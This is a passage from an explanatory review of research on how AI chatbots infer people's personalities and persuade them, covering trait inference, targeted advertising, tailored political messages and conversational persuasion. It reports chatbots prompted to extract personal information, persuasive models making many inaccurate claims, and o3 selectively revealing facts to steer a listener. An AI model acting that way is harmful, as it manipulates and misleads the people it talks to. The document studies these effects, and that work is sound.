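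Whether an assistant waits for clues or asks for them matters more than most differences between models. An assistant that waits learns rather little about a person's character from everyday requests. With a system prompt that tells it to ask personal questions, the same model can learn about as much as a system trained on years of somebody's likes. Hanna's assistant switched from waiting to asking when it asked what woke her at night.

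A chatbot can use questions to draw out private facts as well as traits. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that chatbots built to extract personal information got up to 12.5 times as much of it from users. This figure measures how much people disclosed, not how well the chatbot understood them. The underlying paper, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), points out that people can build malicious applications by retraining a model, which takes a lot of labelled data and computing power, or just by prompting it. People also confide in friendly chatbots that haven't been instructed to extract personal information.

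People who are hiding something are harder to learn about. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has studied this with a game in which a questioner tries to infer a fact that the other player may be hiding. The questioner must find questions whose answers depend on the fact, and then decide whether to believe the answers. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AISI, 2026) includes inference among the abilities that AISI researchers have demonstrated in AI models, in a programme of dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants.

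Older models were bad at detecting lies. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Markowitz and Hancock in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard detected lies about as accurately as people did. The models judged almost every statement to be true, even when the prompt was meant to make them suspicious. A model with this bias can do well at questioning people who answer honestly but will fail with anyone who lies to it. These models are several generations old, so their tendency to believe what they are told is weak evidence about current ones.

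### Trait or passing mood?

Hanna could write the same words whether she is an anxious person or a calm one having a bad month, but "high neuroticism" would be a correct entry in her profile only in the first case.

Language models can confuse temporary states with lasting traits. *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) found that GPT-4o mini's scores for neuroticism and conscientiousness were especially sensitive to depression-related shifts among people with symptoms. Depression can last for months and affects how people answer personality questionnaires, so some of this sensitivity may be correct. It becomes an error when the system treats a temporary condition as permanent. The interviews in the other Zhu study carry a similar risk because the participants came from research on people adjusting to illness,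 stress at work and other upheavals.

The usual remedy is to average over time. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo and Settanni (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o to analyse two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italian users, and concluded that combining many inferences made them more reliable and more valid. Averaging reduces the influence of a bad week and makes lasting tendencies easier to detect. This favours companies that hold long histories of their customers over those that meet a customer once.

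A persuader may not want the average, though. The shop wants to know how Hanna feels tonight, when she might buy something, and one conversation can show that better than a questionnaire she filled in last year. The leaked Facebook document about stressed teenagers concerned such moments. A system that measures personality poorly can therefore still be good at noticing when somebody is vulnerable, and low correlations with the Big Five are weak evidence of how well it does this.

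### Stereotypes and the limits of self-report

Errors are larger for some people than for others. In the Facebook data that Peters and Matz used, women scored slightly higher than men on agreeableness when they filled in the questionnaire. GPT-4's ratings showed the same gap, but about six times as large relative to the spread of scores. GPT-4 also rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted, although the questionnaires showed no such differences, and it missed the gap in neuroticism that they did show. Its errors were larger for men on three of the five traits and larger for women on extraversion.

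Stereotypes cannot account for all of the models' accuracy, although these results look like stereotyping. When Peters and Matz looked at men and women separately, the correlations stayed about the same, so the models were picking up real differences between people of the same sex. The models ranked people within each sex about equally well but got the overall level wrong. Comparing a man's score directly with a woman's would therefore be misleading, as would using a fixed cut-off, such as treating everybody who scores above 4 as anxious.

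A profile can also seem more accurate than it is. When Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini three times on the same interviews, the trait scores were very similar each time but barely tracked the questionnaire scores. The model's predictions of individual questionnaire answers were usually within one point on the five-point scale, but a system that always answers 3 would be within one point of everyone who didn't choose 1 or 5. On most items, agreement beyond chance was close to zero.

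The questionnaire is an imperfect measure of personality. People may not know themselves well, or may describe the person they would like to be. Short questionnaires add noise, and the one in the interview study had only two statements for each trait. This noise lowers the correlation even if the inference is perfect. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, an observed r of 0.31 corresponds to about 0.37 with an error-free score (0.31 divided by the square root of 0.7).

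For 68 of the Facebook users, Peters and Matz also had ratings by friends, which correlated with the users' own scores at 0.30 on average. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the friends' at 0.28. On conscientiousness, the models' and friends' ratings agreed more with each other than with the users' own scores. Both sets of ratings may reflect something that people do not admit about themselves, or both may have been skewed by the same misleading cues, such as jokes about being lazy. A sample of 68 people is too small to decide between these explanations.

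A shop has less reason than a psychologist to care which measure is right. If customers the model rates as anxious buy more after some reassurance, the rating is useful to the shop even when the customers would dispute it. Testing whether fitting a message to such a profile makes it more persuasive requires a different kind of experiment.

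## Does a written message persuade more when it is fitted to the reader?

The reader of a static message, such as an advertisement or a leaflet, cannot reply, so the sender has to choose the wording beforehand, using whatever profile of the reader is available. Researchers can test whether the profile helps by comparing a message fitted to the reader with one fitted to somebody else, or with one written for everybody, and these two comparisons often give different results.

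### Personality-matched advertisements on Facebook

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known field tests, three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers select people by their likes but not by their personality. The researchers therefore calculated the average personality of the people behind each like, using a database of users who had shared their likes and taken a 100-item personality questionnaire. Fans of *Stargate* tended to be introverted, for example, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. The researchers used ten likes to define each audience.

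The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for seven days. Some advertisements suited extraverts and others suited introverts, and the researchers showed both kinds to both audiences. The table gives the number of purchases per 100,000 women reached.

| Audience | Advertisements for introverts | Advertisements for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted women | 15.9 | 8.1 |
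| Extraverted women | 11.4 | 14.4 |

Each audience bought more after seeing the advertisement matched to it. Across both audiences, a matched advertisement was 54% more likely to lead to a purchase, although it attracted no more clicks. Matching added about five purchases per 100,000 women, and the result is based on 390 purchases in total. The gain was still worthwhile for the retailer, which paid about £8 in advertising per purchase with matched advertisements and £10 to £16 with mismatched ones.

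The second campaign, for a crossword app, matched advertisements to openness and reached 84,176 people. Matching raised clicks by 38% and installations by 31%, but the gain in installations came entirely from people low in openness. In that group, 0.96% installed the app after a matched advertisement, compared with 0.41% after a mismatched one. People high in openness installed it slightly more often after the mismatched advertisement, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

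In the third campaign, the audience for a bubble-shooting game turned out to be introverted, so the researchers replaced the company's usual text ("Ready? FIRE!") with a gentler one ("Phew! Hard day?"). Installations rose from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached. The campaign had no extraverted audience, so part of the increase may have come from the gentler text being a better advertisement for anyone. Matz and colleagues report further analysis suggesting that this was not the whole explanation.

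In 2018 Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that Facebook had not assigned people to the advertisements at random. Its software shows an advertisement to the members of an audience who seem most likely to respond. The introverted women who saw one advertisement may therefore have been more inclined to buy cosmetics than those who saw the other, in which case the difference in sales would not be due to the wording alone. In the crossword campaign, 18,210 people low in openness saw the matched advertisement and only 8,926 saw the mismatched one, a split too uneven to have come from random assignment with equal odds.

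Matz and her co-authors replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain their results. They had already shown that the effects remained after adjusting for age and, in the crossword campaign, for gender. The pattern in the beauty campaign also supports them, because software that merely favoured one advertisement could not make each advertisement do better with its own audience. But the software predicts how particular people will respond to particular advertisements, so it could have found good customers more easily when an advertisement suited its audience. The campaigns are good evidence that matched advertisements sold more on Facebook, but they cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of Facebook's choice of viewers.

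### Letting a language model write the versions

Matching used to require a copywriter to write a version for each type of person. In 2024, Matz returned to the subject with different co-authors and had ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 write the versions. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) describes this work as four studies comprising seven experiments. The experiments involved 1,788 people and used very short prompts, such as a request for an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic".

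In the early experiments, participants rated on a scale which of two advertisements they preferred, one written for each end of a trait. People high in openness, conscientiousness or extraversion tended to prefer the version written for them, but people high in agreeableness did not. The effects were smaller in the larger sample. With 120 participants, each standard deviation of extraversion went with a 0.40 standard deviation increase in preference for the extraverted version, and the figure for openness was 0.36. With 471 participants, the figures were 0.29 for extraversion and 0.16 for openness.

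In the larger experiment, some participants learned beforehand that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities, and this made no detectable difference. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes a similar result for political advertisements. The effect of matching therefore does not seem to depend on secrecy, which matters for definitions of manipulation that require the influence to be hidden.

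The later experiments were closer to real advertising. When participants saw the iPhone advertisements one at a time, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted were willing to pay about $33 more for the phone in the advertisement aimed at extraverts. In a stricter test, where each participant saw only one version, people still rated a matched advertisement as more effective but were not willing to pay significantly more for the phone.

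For the last experiment, ChatGPT wrote an advertisement for each of 297 people, based on their most extreme trait in a personality test they had taken months before. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to spend $117 more than people who first saw a generic one. The same method produced no significant gain for Nike trainers. The $117 was measured on a slider from $0 to $2,000, and nobody in any of these experiments spent real money.

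Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tried matching in politics. They took ten real British political advertisements and used a language model to score how strongly each would appeal to people high in openness. Participants rated the persuasiveness of the advertisements and answered a questionnaire on their own openness. The measure of mismatch was

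mismatch = |z(reader's openness) − z(advertisement's openness)|,

where z expresses a score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. For each unit of mismatch, ratings fell by 0.07 in a study of 440 people and by 0.08 in one of 804. The researchers then had two models rewrite each advertisement for readers high or low in openness. The fall was 0.01 with GPT-3, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and 0.03 with ChatGPT.

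The AI versions had less than half the effect of the original advertisements. One possible reason is that the AI versions differed only in wording, while the originals also differed in subject, so open-minded readers may have preferred some of the causes.

Simchon and colleagues call these effects "rather small" but argue that they add up. In their simulation, moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But the simulation counts anyone whose rating passes the middle of the scale as persuaded, and a voter can find an advertisement fairly persuasive and still vote the other way.

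### When the general message wins

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured readers' opinions instead of asking them to judge the message. The 8,587 American participants first reported seven demographic attributes, such as age and religion, and three political ones, such as party. GPT-4 then wrote arguments of about 200 words, each for one of four policy positions. Most participants read an argument based on one to nine of their own attributes. Others read one based on incorrect attributes or a general argument that used no personal information, and a control group read nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of argument moved average support compared with the control group.

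| Policy position | Correct attributes | Incorrect attributes | General argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

The general argument beat the correctly tailored one on China and NATO by more than chance would explain. On renewable energy, almost everybody already agreed, so no argument could raise agreement much. Overall, the general argument did better by 1.37 points, but that gap could be chance (P = 0.226), so the experiment does not show that tailoring backfires. The 95% range implied by that P value puts the tailored argument between about 3.6 points worse than the general one and about 0.8 points better, which makes a large benefit from tailoring unlikely. Each additional attribute used for tailoring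 added only 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may appeal to most people, whatever their age or party. GPT-4 may have represented the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately. Or it may have captured a group's average opinion but written as though every member shared it, which could make a message for a 60-year-old Republican, for example, sound stereotyped to the actual reader.

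Teeny and Matz objected that the experiment had used simple demographic facts rather than rich psychological characteristics, and had not personalised the messages enough. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that tailoring with AI might work under other conditions. But they pointed out that party, age and race strongly shape political attitudes, and that real campaigns have this information but seldom have personality scores. The experiment is a good test of what a campaign could do with a voter file, but it provides only indirect evidence about psychographic targeting.

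Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*) later found a similar result in two studies of controversial American issues. Messages that a language model customised for the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

### Newer tests with real audiences and real money

All these early experiments used models that are now several generations old. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 used somewhat newer models, and some measured people's behavior.

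In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran AI-written advertisements on Meta's platforms. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to advertise *Guardian* articles to women, men, young adults and older adults. The models personalised the text by changing its tone, introducing a theme that supposedly interested the group, or emphasising details already in the article. For a piece about hiking, the last method might stress endurance for men and scenery for women. The researchers chose the best advertisements for a single article and ran them in Britain alongside a general version and a picture without text.

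Personalised versions did not significantly increase engagement such as likes, shares and comments, and some reduced it in particular groups. The test used one article and a budget of €20 a day for three days per version, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. Changing the text can also change who reads it, a problem Eckles, Gordon and Johnson had raised about Facebook research. Meta's testing tool divides an audience into separate groups, but its software still chooses whom to reach within each group. In another experiment, El Fraihi and colleagues gave Meta no instructions about whom to target, and found that personalised wording alone could shift delivery towards the intended group by up to 8%.

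Donations offer a cleaner test because researchers can control who sees which message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, who read short appeals for six charities. Each participant saw one personalised, one generic and one falsely personalised appeal written by a human, and one of each written by GPT-4.5. The personalisation used age, gender, politics and religiosity, so for the falsely personalised appeals, a religious, right-leaning man over 55 might see a post meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities, and the researchers passed on whatever they gave.

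Caffier and colleagues found that false personalisation made appeals less effective in the first experiment and correct personalisation made them more effective in the second. This suggests that demographic tailoring can sometimes work, although the decision involved only ten cents. The more consistent result was that the AI's appeals raised slightly more money than the human ones in both experiments. The human writers had academic training in behavioural science in the first experiment, were paid members of the public in the second, and were not professional fundraisers in either.

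*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human advertisements in two studies. In the first, language models and human experts wrote advertisements for people high in openness or neuroticism. The 400 participants preferred the AI versions 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. The second study dropped personality and used general selling methods, such as citing an authority or saying that a product is popular. Its 800 participants preferred the AI versions 59.1% of the time. The two studies used different materials, so the contrast does not prove that general appeals suit AI better. But it fits the political experiments, in which the models' writing skill mattered more than their knowledge of the reader.

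### Why the results disagree

Some traits are easier for a writer to use than others. In the ChatGPT experiments, matching messages to openness and extraversion had the most reliable effects, while matching them to agreeableness had none. One suggested reason is that agreeable people are easier to persuade with any message. Simchon and colleagues cite a review of 702 experimental tests of matching messages to people's motives, which found an average correlation of 0.17 between matching and persuasion. This is a small effect, and the review covered a much wider range of motives than the Big Five.

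The product also affects whether matching works. In their first study, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write advertisements for flu vaccination and smartwatches, aimed at Chinese adults high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Of the four combinations of product and trait, only the vaccine messages for conscientiousness showed a matching effect. The smartwatch advertisement for people low in openness listed health data, calls and payments, while the one for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and left out the main reasons for buying one. The model had changed the argument as well as the style, and readers in general preferred the practical version.

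In their second study, Xu and colleagues told the model to mention the same functions in every version and vary only the style. Matching effects then appeared across several traits and topics. A third study found that some styles suit a topic whoever is reading. People generally preferred an extraverted style for music festivals and an agreeable one for donations. An advertiser who tests only the extraverted festival advertisement on extraverts could therefore attribute its success to personality targeting when it would have succeeded anyway.

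The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. On NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts found that correct tailoring moved opinion 5.62 points and incorrect tailoring only 0.96. An experiment with only those two groups would have made targeting look nearly six times as effective. But their general argument moved opinion 8.37 points, so a campaign would have done better without targeting. The studies of beauty and crossword campaigns on Facebook, and Simchon and colleagues' study of political advertisements, compared matched with mismatched messages, so they don't show whether an advertiser should use a profile at all.

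Ratings of persuasiveness are also a weak substitute for measuring persuasion. Simchon and colleagues defend them by citing a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated with attitudes or intentions at 0.41, but a correlation of that size leaves most of the variation unexplained. El Fraihi and colleagues tested their advertisements in surveys and on Meta. Most groups surveyed preferred the general version, but it did no better than the others on Meta. Older adults thought their peers would prefer the one approach that significantly reduced engagement among older adults.

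Comparing two persuasive messages requires an especially large sample, because the difference between them is usually much smaller than the effect of either one. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs about 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, or somewhat fewer if it also measures opinions beforehand. Hackenburg and Margetts had only about 1,400 people in the group that read the general argument. Small experiments miss most effects of this size and tend to overestimate the ones they detect.

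### What a wrong guess costs

Even if matching works, a sender must first guess each reader's type correctly. Suppose the travel shop advertises its sleep-tracking ring by email, with a reassuring version for anxious customers and a playful one for calm customers. The right version raises a customer's opinion of the ring by 6 points and the wrong version raises it by 4. If the shop guesses correctly with probability p, the average gain is

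6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p.

Choosing each customer's email by coin toss gains 5 points. Choosing with 63% accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.40 between inferred and true scores, gains 5.26 points, less than the 5.5 points from sending everybody one general email. The shop would need 75% accuracy to equal the general email. Under the same assumptions as before, this requires a correlation of about 0.71, roughly the correlation between people's scores on a personality questionnaire taken twice, a year apart.

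This calculation slightly understates the benefit of targeting because it treats every mistake as equally harmful. Most mistakes concern people near the median for anxiety, who probably don't mind much which email they get. Suppose instead that the benefit of the right email and the harm of the wrong one grow in proportion to a customer's distance from the median, and that perfect targeting still gives 6 points on average. The average gain is then 5 + r, because the customers in each half are on average only r times as far from the median as they would be if the shop knew everyone's true score. With r = 0.40, the gain is 5.4 points, still less than the general email gives.

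The shop could also keep the general email for most customers and tailor only when it is fairly sure. On these assumptions, tailoring is worthwhile for the roughly one-third of customers whose inferred score is at least one standard deviation from the average.

| Strategy | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Choose a version by tossing a coin | 5.00 |
| Target everyone, all mistakes equally costly | 5.26 |
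| Target everyone, mistakes near the median cost less | 5.40 |
| Send everyone the general email | 5.50 |
| Target the most extreme third, general email for the rest | 5.58 |
| Target everyone with perfect knowledge | 6.00 |

The mixed strategy beats the general email by only 0.08 points. Writing extra versions with a language model costs almost nothing, so this gain might still be profitable for a company with millions of customers, but it is far smaller than the promises made for psychographics. A better model might not widen the gap, because it could improve the general email too.

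The averages from Hackenburg and Margetts are even less favourable to targeting than these invented figures. Correctly tailored messages had an effect of 4.83 points, incorrectly tailored messages 3.12 and the general argument 6.20, so tailoring would need an accuracy of (6.20 − 3.12) / (4.83 − 3.12), or 180%, to match the general argument. The estimates have wide margins of error, but taken at face value they mean that GPT-4's tailored messages would have been less persuasive than its general argument even if it had been right about every reader.

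## Why do conversations with AI persuade, and what does knowing the person add?

A chatbot can use each of a person's replies to shape its next message, so some of the persuasion credited to a profile may have happened without one. To judge what the profile adds, it helps to know how persuasive a chatbot is when it starts with no information about the person.

### Conversation against a single message

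In their experiments with nearly 77,000 UK adults, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. Conversation moved opinion 2.9 percentage points further than a message with GPT-4o and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5, making it 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, so the messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points. Participants in the conversations could leave after two turns without losing pay, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. They probably read far more than 200 words, so part of the advantage may come from the extra text rather than the exchange.

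Argyle and colleagues found that conversation persuaded people no better than a single message. In May 2024, they had GPT-4 argue against the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on politics in the classroom. Some participants read one message, while others had a six-turn exchange in which the model either argued its case or conducted a motivational interview, a technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. Most of these approaches moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points, so chance probably doesn't explain why the results conflict with those of Hackenburg and colleagues. A better explanation is that the exchanges lasted a few minutes at most and the interviewer, by design, offered no new information.

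### Facts worked better than listening

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied how the models argued. A basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others prescribed a strategy:

- giving facts and evidence
- telling stories
- pointing out that other people agree
- borrowing the style of parliamentary debate
- drawing out the person's views before arguing, which campaigners call deep canvassing
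- fitting the case to the person's moral values, known as moral reframing

An eighth prompt described all of these and let the model choose.

The prompt for facts and evidence moved opinion most, by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Deep canvassing and moral reframing moved it less than the basic prompt did, although they rely most on what the listener thinks and values.

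To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. In a sample of messages, its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. That figure can't be read as the effect of adding one claim, because the researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change a model's tone.

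Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. A fact-checking model rated 81% of claims as accurate overall, but for the March 2025 GPT-4o the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues also selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt and training used. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained about 22 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate.

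The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people change their minds. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, a conversation in which nearly a third of the claims are inaccurate is not rational persuasion, even if it consists entirely of evidence and argument.

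The case for information density is less clear with newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same information prompt to seven models in two experiments with about 19,000 people and found no overall benefit. In the second experiment, the prompt cut GPT-5's effect on the share of people taking its side from 20 percentage points to 11, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose slightly, from 17 points to 20. Opinion shifted no more in conversations that cited more sources and numbers, but it shifted much more in those that urged people to do something specific, such as calling a state representative. One possible reason the prompt didn't help overall is that recent models already use plenty of evidence, so telling them to add more makes some of them lecture.

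Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in conversations about three elections, and their results support the view that facts help AI persuade. Chen and colleagues say the study tested this by forbidding the AI to use facts and evidence, and object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general, which would also make it less persuasive.

### How AI compares with expert persuaders

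AI's lead over human persuaders is recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, found in a May 2025 search, with 17,422 participants in total. The difference in persuasiveness between models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and in most of the studies they wrote single messages.

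*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports experiments from October 2025 to May 2026 that used much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and much stronger human opponents. Participants were not told whether they were typing to a person or an AI. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues they thought they could argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

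| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans.

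The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters learned to make more claims, and their effect rose to 9.7 points, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points in that experiment.

Limiting the AI's speed and message length had a much larger effect. A debater typically took 95 seconds to send 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. When held to the debaters' speed and length, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% range from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's. Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only about 7 points lower for how well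 it understood them.

This suggests that AI's lead came mainly from the amount it could say, although the restriction changed its speed, length and number of claims together. Typing also held the debaters back. They produced about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking, and most people speak several times faster. A debater might do better aloud, but the experiments did not test speech.

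Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

Most of the persuasion did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of its effect after one month, so these effects seem to fade gradually over several months.

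### Changing an opinion is not the same as prompting an action

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people say they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* instead asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

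The conditions' effects on opinions were only weakly correlated with their effects on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation remains possible, but the results for individual strategies also suggest a weak relationship. Giving people facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions and the least effective for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

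The two effects also occurred mainly in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Someone who already agrees has little to learn from another fact but may well need prompting to sign.

Facts can still prompt action when they are about the action itself. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6, which was prompted to explain what a donation achieves. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

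This limits what research on tailoring can establish, because most of it measures opinions. The travel shop wants Hanna to buy a sleep-tracking ring. Even if a profile of her hardly changes her opinion of the ring, it might still help the assistant choose when to offer it.

### What a profile added

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of giving a model information about the person.

1. They added the participant's initial rating of the issue and written explanation of it to the model's prompt.
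2. They trained models further on persuasive conversations from earlier in the project. About half of these examples came with the participant's rating and explanation and nine other facts, including age, education, party and trust in AI.
3. They gave the same facts to the second model that picked the most promising of several candidate replies. A random half of participants had their facts withheld from this model, so the comparison shows what the facts added to its choices.

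On average, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% range from 0.22 to 0.64. No tailoring method added more than one point in any experiment. The range excludes zero, but the gain is only about a twentieth of the 9.4-point effect of an average conversation. Most of the other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested had much larger effects.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different training after its initial learning from text | 3.5 |
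| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive replies | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring to the person | 0.4 |

### What the 81% figure compares

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of the opponents received demographic information about them. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person who lacked it.

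The 81.2% increase is in the odds, not the probability. If two opponents are equally persuasive, the odds that either one does better are 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.812 to 1, a probability of 1.812/2.812, or 64.4%. The abstract also reports that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive in 64.4% of the pairs where the opponents were not equally persuasive.

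The 81% figure compares GPT-4 with personal information to humans without it, so it reflects both tailoring and the replacement of a human with GPT-4, not tailoring alone. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives the other comparisons, with a slightly different main figure.

| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement, compared with a human without personal information |
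|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | 81.7% higher |
| GPT-4 without it | 21.3% higher, which could be chance |
| A human with personal information | 17.4% lower, which could be chance |

Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 gives 1.50, so GPT-4's odds were about 50% higher with the information than without it. If the groups' results were about equally variable, the 95% range for this figure runs from almost no benefit to slightly more than double the odds. The experiment suggests that tailoring helped GPT-4, but it is far too small to show by how much, and Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiments found very little benefit from tailoring.

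In *Tailored Truths* (2025), personalised debates with a language model changed opinions less than plain debates did, and debates that used fabricated statistics changed them about as much as plain ones. A system that combined several models and used both personalisation and fabricated statistics changed opinions the most. Personalisation may need strong material to be effective, even if that material is invented, but the larger effect could also have come from using several models.

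### When the model knows what a listener values

Age and party are only rough clues to what somebody wants. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the persuader knows the listener's values exactly, and whether it can learn them by asking.

The game has three policy proposals, each of which affects three things. In one version these are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader wants the listener to choose proposal A and knows all nine effects. The listener does not know four of them and at first prefers proposal C. Two particular facts will lead the listener to choose A, but a listener who learns everything will choose B, so a persuader who reveals everything will lose. In some games the persuader could see the listener's values and knowledge,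 and in others it had to work them out.

The model was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The table shows how often it and human persuaders succeeded.

| Listener | o3, values hidden | o3, values visible | Humans, values hidden | Humans, values visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that follows strict rules | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People acting on assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
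| People acting on their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

o3 did no better than chance against the program when it had to discover the values itself. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. But it persuaded real people about half the time without seeing their values, while asking less than one question per game on average. People are more forgiving than the program because they volunteer what they care about and may go along with the persuader when two options look equally good to them.

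Seeing people's own values raised o3's success from 43% to 94%, by far the largest benefit from a profile in any of these experiments with human listeners. The figure is uncertain because it compares only 23 games with 18. Moore and colleagues discarded more than half of the games in that experiment, mostly because the listener's first choice did not fit the values they had stated in a survey, and the difference was no longer statistically significant under looser exclusion rules. A profile is also unusually useful in this game because the persuader sees the exact preferences that bear on the decision. A shop would rarely know as much about Hanna. Still, the result shows that information about a person can matter a great deal when it bears directly on the choice.

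### Adapting to a racing heart

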